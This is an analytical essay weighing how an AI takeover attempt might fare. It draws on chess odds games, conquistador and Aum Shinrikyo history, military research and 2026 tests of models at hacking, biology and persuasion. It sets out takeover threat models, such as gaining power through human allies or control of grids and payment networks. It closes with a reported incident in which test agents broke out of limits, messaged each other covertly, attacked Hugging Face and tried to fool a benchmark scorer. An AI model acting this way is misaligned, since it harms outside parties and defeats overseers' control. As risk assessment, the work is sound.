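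Both chess players know from the first move that they are playing, and each can see the whole board. In the report's terms, the target is already countering. Titotal's comparison therefore assumes that people discover the AI early. One reader replied that this skips the hardest part, because detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence. Odds chess can't help settle that disagreement, but it suggests that skill can overcome a surprisingly large handicap even when the other side is fully alert.

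Odds games do let us measure the effect of time. At rook odds, humans performed about 600 rating points better with 90 minutes than with three, although Leela played at about the same speed in both cases. If something similar is true outside chess, people would benefit greatly from slowing a conflict down, for example by cutting network connections or requiring human approval for large payments. But they would have to slow the AI down too, because outside chess it doesn't automatically have to wait for its opponent to move.

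Players in the queen-for-knight challenge found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela would let them repeat moves when it was far behind. A draw didn't help them win the prize, but people facing an attempted takeover might be very happy with one. If neither side can defeat the other and people keep control of their governments and infrastructure, the takeover has failed. Unlike in a drawn chess game, though, the AI might survive and try again.

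Leela became good at playing from behind through hundreds of thousands of practice games and years of work by people who could see what was going wrong. An AI attempting a takeover would have no record of earlier takeovers to learn from. It could rehearse parts of the plan, such as breaking into a copy of a company's network, and test its persuasiveness on the people it talks to every day, but rehearsing how governments would react to all of it at once would be much harder. A sufficiently general intelligence might need far less practice than a chess program, but Stockfish shows that a system can be superhuman at the normal game and still play badly from an unfamiliar starting position.

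## Historical cases of small groups attempting large conquests or mass harm

Historians have no complete list of attempted conquests, whereas the people who run odds chess record every game, including the ones the stronger side lost. The few hundred Spaniards who overthrew the Aztec Empire are famous, but few people have heard of the expeditions that starved, and a plot that its members gave up may have left no trace. Three successes by small forces would be famous whether they came from three attempts or a hundred, but three out of three would mean that small forces were much more dangerous. The record also cannot include an attempt that killed everyone, since nobody would have survived to write it down.

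### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that a small force with modest advantages can occasionally conquer a large part of the world. He was answering people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. The table gives the essay's figures for the three conquerors' forces and adds two Spanish expeditions that failed.

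| Leader | Force | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519 | about 500 | Aztec Empire, several million people | Took the capital in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro, 1532 | 168 | Inca Empire, larger than the Aztec | Took the capital within about a year; last resistance ended in 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, from 1506 | usually about 1,000 | Ports around the Indian Ocean | Took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz |
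| Pánfilo de Narváez, 1528 | about 300 | Florida | Four men reached Mexico eight years later |
| Hernando de Soto, 1539 | about 600 | What is now the south-eastern United States | De Soto and about half his men died; no conquest |

Kokotajlo expected the objection that these were hand-picked successes. He replied that three such conquerors from one corner of Europe within a few decades seem too many for luck, and that he found Albuquerque only after guessing from the other two that there would be a similar case. He also denies that the conquistadors had many failures for each success, but they had more failures than he suggests. Cortés defeated Narváez, another Spanish commander, in Mexico in 1520. De Soto, who had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, copied the tactic of taking local rulers hostage until one of them, Tascalusa, led him into an ambush. Even Albuquerque, who by Kokotajlo's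 account completed his plan by 1513, failed that year to capture Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea. Chinese fleets drove off the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522.

The success rate was therefore well below three out of three, but it still seems high for such small forces. A historian could estimate it by listing the size, allies and outcome of every expedition of the period.

Kokotajlo attributes the victories to technology and to "strategic and diplomatic cunning". The Spaniards had steel armour, horses and guns, but their armour didn't make them invulnerable and their gunpowder was limited. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. The Spaniards also knew which promises they could break, which outrages people would tolerate and whom they could win over. Kokotajlo thinks they had learned this from earlier conquests, such as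 the conquest of the Canary Islands.

The historian Matthew Restall gives the Spaniards less credit for the conquest. He argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native and black allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. A hostile review in Times Higher Education, *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), complains that earlier historians had already dissected many of the myths Restall attacks. That is a fair criticism of the book's originality, but it also suggests that Restall was not alone in rejecting those myths.

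Kokotajlo's own figures fit Restall's account. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, so at most about one soldier in 80 on their side was Spanish. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. The two armies may have been about the same size, and winning a battle between similar armies takes no extraordinary advantage, but it was extraordinary that the Spaniards ended up with at least 80,000 allies.

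Cortés may not deserve all the credit for that either. His most important ally, the city of Tlaxcala, had been fighting the Aztecs for decades and had its own reasons to want them gone. The Publishers Weekly review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the native leaders in Restall's account as shrewd, pragmatic people pursuing their own political aims. Much of what we know about Cortés's cunning comes from his letters to the king of Spain. He had set out in defiance of the king's governor in Cuba, so he had good reason to make himself look brilliant.

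### Disease

According to a SuperSummary study guide, Restall lists five factors that together explain the Spanish conquest better than superior weapons do, and the first is epidemic disease. Matthew Barnett, a reader of Kokotajlo's essay, thought disease undermined the whole argument. Smallpox wrecked the Aztec chain of command, and before Pizarro arrived, an epidemic had killed the Inca emperor and set off a war between his sons. Barnett added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states were no better armed than the Aztecs and Incas. Africans had immunity to the diseases Europeans carried.

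Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories, and that losing 90% of its people would make a state perhaps ten times weaker, whereas the conquistadors had faced odds far worse than ten to one. The second reply assumes that a state weakens only in proportion to the people it loses. If an epidemic kills the generals, the officials and the people who grow the food, the survivors may be unable to organise any resistance. The timing in Mexico partly supports Kokotajlo, since Cortés had taken the emperor hostage before smallpox arrived in 1520. But Cortés had lost control of the capital by the time the epidemic hit it, and he retook it only afterwards.

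Albuquerque is Kokotajlo's strongest example on this point, because no plague or civil war helped him and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. But he wanted ports, which ships with heavy guns could attack from the sea, and he left India's large inland states alone. His success is evidence that a small force can seize a few valuable places, which is a much smaller achievement than ruling everyone who depends on them.

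Kokotajlo then read several histories of the conquests and reported in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that they had not changed the overall conclusion.

### From conquistadors to AI

There is no reason to think the conquistadors were more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had different equipment, more experience of overseas conquest and better information. Pizarro knew what Cortés had done in Mexico a decade earlier, and the Inca emperor Atahualpa almost certainly did not. An AI would not have this particular advantage, because its opponents would also know about Cortés. Kokotajlo accepts that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might bring the same benefits. The argument depends on this suggestion, but the historical cases can't support it because none of them involved a gap in intelligence.

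Kokotajlo's more useful suggestion is that an AI could take power through human allies. He imagines a war between two groups of humans, rather than between humans and robots, in which one group has AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end the advisers are in charge. The AI would need better software for drones, hacking, intelligence and propaganda, but no new physical technology. Tlaxcala had good reason to ally with the Spaniards, who helped it defeat its old enemy and broke their treaties only later. Each side in a modern war might likewise have good reason to accept an AI's help, even if everyone would be safer if both refused.

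A weak attacker could plausibly become strong this way. The AI would have to hide its goals but not its existence. This would work only if people were in conflict with one another and some of them trusted the AI more than they trusted their enemies.

### When the targets began to resist

The Aztec and Inca rulers both knew about the invaders. Moctezuma, the Aztec emperor, had reports of the Spaniards months before they reached his capital, and received them warily. Atahualpa, the Inca ruler, let Pizarro approach because Pizarro said he came in peace, and because 168 men did not look dangerous when Atahualpa had an army camped nearby. Both rulers were at most alert, and misjudged the invaders' aims and what they would dare to do. The popular story that they mistook the Spaniards for gods is mostly wrong, as Kokotajlo and Restall point out.

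Serious resistance in Tenochtitlan began in 1520, more than a year after Cortés landed. The Aztecs succeeded at first, besieging the Spaniards in the palace and killing many of them as they fled the city at night. But Cortés found shelter in Tlaxcala and returned the next year with a far larger army. The Aztecs were now fighting as hard as they could, but they lost. They would probably have won easily if they had attacked when Cortés first landed, when he had about 500 men and few allies.

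In Peru it took more than three years. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped in 1536 and raised a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. He could not retake the capital, Cuzco, and his followers drifted away. By then the Spaniards had horses inside the city walls, native allies and more ships on the way.

Early resistance would therefore have mattered much more than late resistance did, because the attackers had used the time to gather strength. This supports the worry that people might recognise a hostile AI too late. However, people have been discussing hostile AI for decades, which gives them an advantage over Atahualpa, who had never heard of anyone like Pizarro.

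By contrast, Spain never fully conquered the Mapuche of southern Chile. Their leader Lautaro had been a groom for the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, and had learned how the Spaniards fought and what their horses could not do. After he escaped, he had his warriors attack in relays on ground difficult for cavalry, so that fresh men kept facing tired horses. In 1553 they killed Valdivia and all the Spaniards with him. The Mapuche later became expert riders. After they killed another governor in 1598, they forced Spain to give up its towns south of the Biobío River, and they stayed independent until Chile occupied the region in the nineteenth century.

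European diseases killed many Mapuche as well, and the Spaniards who fought them had much the same weapons as the conquerors of Peru. But the Mapuche had time to learn, a leader who had studied the Spaniards from the inside, and no emperor to kidnap. Humanity has no emperor either, so an AI would find it hard to win by capturing the top of a single hierarchy. But humanity has a fairly small number of power grids, cloud computing companies and payment networks, and an attacker might use control of these as Cortés used his control of Moctezuma.

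### Aum Shinrikyo

Unlike a group seeking conquest, a group that only wants to kill does not need to win people over. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came to believe that it should hasten the apocalypse. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and two dozen or so properties in Japan, and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. One senior member was a doctor, and the head of the biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level.

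The cult's biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. Its nerve gas attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill, as CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports. This was a tiny fraction of the harm the cult wanted to cause.

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, drew on interviews with the cult's former leaders to find out why it fell so far short of its goals. Many of the reasons were organisational. Secrecy kept the cult from recruiting or consulting people with the skills it lacked. Rank, rather than knowledge, determined who made technical decisions. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara, the same problem Elkus described among Putin's officials. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks themselves, and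 they were easily distracted, with several travelling to Serbia to look for plans for an earthquake machine. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that a paranoid and fantasy-prone group is badly suited to the scientific judgement that biological weapons demand.

The police could have stopped the cult much earlier. In 1989, its members murdered a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. Police collected samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack. CNAS quotes the study's description of the police as "remarkably lax".

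Yet even this feeble response hindered the cult. In 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a weapons plant on the land. The cult mistakenly took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its facilities. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *AUM SHINRIKYŌ TIMELINE* records that on 18 March 1995 Asahara learned that police were planning a raid and ordered the subway attack, which his followers carried out two days later. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the hurry made the attack less deadly than it could have been. But the threat of a raid also caused the attack to happen when it did, so a countermeasure can save lives overall and still provoke the attacker to strike.

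A more capable attacker would avoid some of these failures. An AI system would be less likely to waste months on an earthquake machine, and one that already had the relevant knowledge would not need to risk consulting outsiders. Controlled trials of AI help in biology test part of this claim. But Bleek notes that hands-on skill with living organisms was one of the main things the cult lacked, and that several further obstacles would have stopped it even if it had overcome the first. Persistence did little for the biological programme because the cult's repeated attempts shared these weaknesses and so were far from independent.

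Bleek warns against generalising from such a strange group, and thinks its incompetence mattered about as much as the inherent difficulty of the task. He knows of only one other such non-state effort, the anthrax letters of 2001. Two cases are too few to estimate how often a competent group would succeed, but they suggest that money, motivation and scientific degrees are not enough, even against police who are hardly looking.

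### How armies use what they have

Ordinary wars provide many more cases, and the evidence from them includes the losers. In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle asked what decides battles. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) explains that Biddle sorted existing theories into three groups: those that emphasise greater numbers, better technology or "force employment". Force employment means the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its troops and weapons.

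Biddle argues that force employment has mattered more than the other two since about 1900. By the First World War, firepower had become so deadly that soldiers who advanced in the open in large groups were killed. By 1918 armies had worked out what he calls the "modern system", in which soldiers spread out, use cover, and move in small units while others fire to suppress the enemy, with reserves held behind the front. Doing this well protects an army from much of the effect of better weapons, while an army that does it badly suffers more with every improvement in the enemy's weapons, as Iraq's well-equipped forces did in 1991.

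Biddle found that standard measures of national strength predict the winners of wars about as well as a coin toss. Before the 1991 Gulf War, most forecasts of American losses were more than ten times too high. Anyone who predicts the result of a conflict with AI by counting soldiers or copies of a model should expect errors at least as large.

The claim has limits. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Biddle* (2006) points out that Biddle allows numbers and technology to overwhelm better tactics in some cases. It adds that advanced technology would probably have won the Gulf War for the American-led coalition whatever tactics it used. According to *Military Power* (2005), a review of the book, Biddle gives force employment only as large a role as numbers and technology. He also studied conventional land wars over territory, which are very different from a secret plan or an attack on computer networks.

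In one respect, Biddle's finding supports fears about AI. If skill in using resources matters more than the amount, then humanity's enormous lead in resources is less reassuring than it looks, and an AI that gained control of an army might use it much more effectively than its generals had.

But thousands of junior officers and soldiers have to learn the skill Biddle describes, so a brilliant commander cannot supply it alone. Many states fail to teach it, even though the techniques are public and a century old. An AI advising a badly trained army would have the same trouble. It would have less trouble with robots or drones, which it could control directly, but it would first have to get them. Biddle also finds that when both sides use the modern system, new technology has changed the results little. Competent defenders therefore give a cleverer opponent less to exploit.

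The conquistadors show that an attacker need not start out stronger than everyone else combined. Cortés began with about 500 men and finished with an army as large as his enemy's. But his success is a poor basis for estimating an AI's chances, because the comparison leaves out many failed attempts and the winners were no cleverer than the losers. The cases are more informative about defenders. The Aztecs and Incas gave a small attacker time to recruit allies, Japanese police disrupted a group that was much better funded than they realised, and the Mapuche held off the Spaniards for centuries once they had learned how to fight them.

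## Controlled tests of the abilities an attack would need

Unlike historical cases, controlled tests let researchers give the same task to a weak AI model and a strong one and measure the difference. The best recent tests cover hacking, laboratory biology and political persuasion. As models have become more capable, their hacking scores have risen steeply and their persuasion scores slowly. The main biology trial compared people using AI with people working without it, so it does not show how much a stronger model would help. Almost none of these tests included anyone trying to stop the attacker.

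### Simulated company networks

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for the models to attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and the full attack takes 32 steps. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so this range does not test whether it could break in from outside.

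*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A better model therefore made much more difference than a bigger budget, although anyone with enough money can buy more tokens.

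None of those seven models finished the attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model did even better. That version was also the first model to finish the institute's other range, Cooling Tower.

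The AI Security Institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker to find. The institute expected the range to remain difficult for some time, but two OpenAI models solved it the first time the institute used it (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

| Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
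| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking.

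Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching or responding, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). It was therefore not really a contest, even though going from no successes to only successes within a few months resembles the contest formula with a high *m*, where a small lead is decisive. A model that has the skill to beat an unchanging network once will usually beat it again. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, though no passwords. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

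AI models have improved quickly at shorter hacking tasks. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months using a 50% success rate. Mythos Preview later completed all six of the institute's longest tasks every time, so those tasks no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

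In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the best models that anyone can download performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a somewhat weaker downloadable model. If the gap stays this small, keeping the best hacking models private will give defenders only a few months to prepare.

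### Adding a defender

In most cyber ranges, setting off an alarm has no consequences for the attacker. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) changed this by adding a second AI agent to defend the network. The attacking agent took over every machine when the network was undefended, but its success rate fell to between 0% and 55% against the defender.

This is some of the most relevant evidence available, because the target was countering the attack, which made a very large difference. But the defender was an AI, and could respond much faster than a hospital's overworked IT department. The result also does not show how much a more capable attacker would gain against the same defender. To find out, researchers would need to vary the attacker's and defender's models separately.

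In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success on short tasks rose from 94% with Sol to 100% with Astra at attacking networks, from 85% to 100% at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only from 51% to 52% at evasion. If skill at attacking is growing faster than skill at hiding, that matters a great deal for a plan that depends on secrecy. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models on one company's tasks, and developers may not have tried to improve evasion.

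Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. That seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result, which the institute says supports a "Critical" rating for the model. A model qualifies for that OpenAI rating if, for example, it can carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The most likely explanation is that Irregular's toughest targets were better protected than Zero Energy, especially after the configuration mistake. Each tester decides how much security makes a target "hardened", because the term has no agreed meaning.

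These results depend on the software a model is given as well as its general capability. The consulting firm Booz Allen set 18 models against a live corporate network, and only Claude Mythos got all the way through. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the model Booz Allen had ranked 15th matched the leader once the firm gave it additional attack software. Defenders who looked only at a model's general test scores could badly underestimate what someone might do with it.

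### Turning flaws into attacks

Many software flaws merely crash a program. Turning one into an exploit, an attack that gives the attacker control, takes further work. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on this task using 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and the core of the Linux operating system. They told each model about the flaw and gave it two hours to produce a working exploit. They first turned off modern software's standard protections against such attacks, then repeated the successful cases with the protections on.

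| Model | Working exploits, protections off | Working exploits, protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |

The protections stopped 94% of GPT-5.4's exploits but only 71% of Mythos Preview's. More capable models produced more exploits, and the protections stopped a smaller share of them. However, unlike a security team, the protections do not watch for the attacker or change in response.

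More time also helped the stronger model more. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after two hours. Opus 4.7, though newer, did worse than Opus 4.6, partly because it often classed a flaw as unusable early and stopped working on it.

OpenAI has since reported a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym for GPT-6 Astra, up from GPT-5.5's 13% in the original study, although the testing conditions may differ. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on an older test, ExploitBench, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. A perfect score on an old test can therefore greatly overstate how well a model would do against current software.

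GPT-5.5 produced no exploits under ordinary prompting when OpenAI's usual filters were on. Those filters protect against customers who misuse the company's service, but they would not restrain a stolen copy or a downloadable model. One ExploitGym test also went beyond its bounds and later became a real attack.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists but lacked hands-on skill with living organisms. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could give people that kind of skill. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of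 the time, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help with one of those tasks, growing cells, in which 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but a difference of that size could be chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

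The trial therefore rules out a huge effect on a typical task, but the effect could still be large enough to worry about. So few people finished that the trial would probably not have detected a doubling of the odds of finishing. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% to finish with AI and 12% without, so they overestimated both how well novices would do on their own and how much AI would help them.

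AI help made a much larger difference on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that it raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. An advantage like this might not carry over to laboratory work, for several reasons. Experts write the test questions in precise technical terms, whereas a novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave the novices incorrect genetic sequences and told them to use the wrong materials. Some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are also easier to learn by watching someone, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

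The participants may not have used the AI well either. Two in five never uploaded an image to it. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

AI helped people get further even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and for 21 of them, the share of people who completed the step was higher in the AI group than in the group without AI. A biological attack needs the whole procedure to work, so this improvement might be useless to an attacker with only eight weeks but could matter much more to one with two years.

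Nobody resisted the participants, who had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire any materials. A real attacker would have to get a laboratory and materials without making a supplier or the police suspicious. In other ways the trial was harder than real life, because participants could not ask an expert for help or study at home. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst that AI could do.

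AI developers have been more cautious than these results might seem to require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This caution is reasonable when a mistake could be catastrophic, but failing to rule out such help does not show that the models would provide it.

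An AI acting for itself would start in much the same position as the AI in the trial if it hired people with no laboratory experience to do its work. Hiring experienced technicians would work better, but they would be more likely to realise what they were making.

### Changing people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much more persuasive each change made the AI.

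| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Further training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Further training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, a developer would need about two million times as much to gain another ten points from size alone. The effect in the table is clear only when the models have the same further training. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable effect of size among models that companies had trained differently. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than they would expect to gain from 100 times the computing power.

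The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. These are large effects for a short conversation. An AI set up this way made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. But lying does not seem to have made it persuasive, since telling a model to make things up did not improve its results.

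A month after talking with GPT-4o, people had kept 36% to 42% of the shift in their opinions, so a ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four points. A month is long enough to affect an election, but an AI that needed supporters for years would have to keep talking to them.

The participants apparently knew they were talking to an AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether concealing this would make the AI more persuasive. No one argued the other side or warned participants that the AI might have a hostile goal. Participants were paid, and the researchers doubt that people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI in ordinary life.

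The participants also had nothing at stake, so the average shift in opinion is weak evidence of how often an AI could get an engineer to hand over a password. But an AI that needed only one accomplice and could talk to millions of people could look for the few who were lonely, greedy or already sympathetic. The experiments were not designed to measure its success with them.

### Why hacking has improved fastest

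The three sets of results use different units, so they can't be plotted on one graph, but hacking has clearly gained more from general progress in AI than persuasion has. The newest models in the persuasion experiments date from early 2025, so the comparison leaves out the large jumps of 2026, and persuasion may have improved faster since then.

The difference may be due to how quickly and easily models can practice each skill. A model attacking a practice network usually gets a result within seconds and can try again without losing anything. Developers can run the same exercise thousands of times during training. In biology, it may take days to find out that an experiment on cells has failed. Persuading people also takes time, and they may later return to their earlier views. The slow gains in persuasion fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI has little room to outperform humans at it,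 but the experiments compared models mainly with each other, so they do not show how close any of them is to a human limit.

Hacking is easy to learn because it gives quick feedback. An attacker would get less of that feedback in a real attack, where a failure can alert the target. The tests with the fastest-rising scores are therefore the ones that differ most from a struggle against an alert opponent.

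### From separate skills to a whole campaign

Unlike a quiz, a cyber range tests how well a model links steps together. But an attack on the whole world would also require an AI to find money and helpers, hide for months and keep what it had taken. According to Thesis9, Zero Energy does not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

Multiplying the success rates from separate tests, as in the chain calculation, would not solve the problem, because researchers measured those rates on targets that were mostly unaware or passive. The tests also have clear goals and automatic scoring. An AI attempting a takeover would have to decide for itself what to do next, often without knowing whether the last step had worked. Current models are weaker at tasks that need such judgement.

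A model that fails a test might still succeed in a real attack. Mythos Preview broke into ExploitGym targets through a flaw other than the intended one in 69 cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes, but they would serve a real attacker just as well. Different models also succeeded on different targets. Together, the models exploited 239 of the flaws across all of the experiments, while no single model exploited more than 157 within two hours. Defenders who planned around the best single model's score would underestimate what several different models could do together.

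Attackers can also build on earlier partial successes. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the policy institute RAND, describes an AI model that took advantage of what a different model had already done to a target, which saved it time and money. If a company stopped one attack but did not fully clean up afterwards, the next could be easier. RAND recommends testing models against active defenders, and the AI Security Institute plans to add active defences to its ranges. Those tests would be most useful if they continued after the defenders noticed the attack, so that researchers could see whether more capable models were also better at recovering from discovery.

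## Real incidents and how they ended

Few of the hacking tests included anyone defending the network. In July 2026, one such test turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and it had security staff, alarms and a live service to protect. The attack is better evidence than any test of what happens when AI agents meet people who resist them, although most of it took place before anyone resisted.

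### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally limit such behaviour. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, without unrestricted internet access.

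About 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work.

The trouble began with tasks in the ExploitGym benchmark that were impossible because nobody can exploit the flaws involved. Ajeya Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ajeya Cotra*, that the benchmark's creators estimate that roughly 30–40% of its flaws are like this. OpenAI had trained the research model to be very persistent, and agents given impossible tasks kept going and looked for ways to cheat.

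*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Hugging Face at first concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they inferred from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the original cheat would have succeeded.

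According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of connected machines).

They did little lasting damage. The only customer content they read was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests, and Hugging Face found its public models and published software intact. The damage was local, in the sense used earlier, and mild compared with what their access allowed. An attacker who wanted to hurt Hugging Face's users might have used that access to try to insert malicious code into software that other companies download.

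### Who noticed, and when

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring flagged agents scanning its research network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal OpenAI service and overloaded it | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
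| By 13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | Its security team cut network access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flagged agents breaking into more of its own systems | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same agents |

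According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI connected the stolen credentials to the attack on Hugging Face when it asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that the attack had already led Hugging Face to do so. A few days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data.

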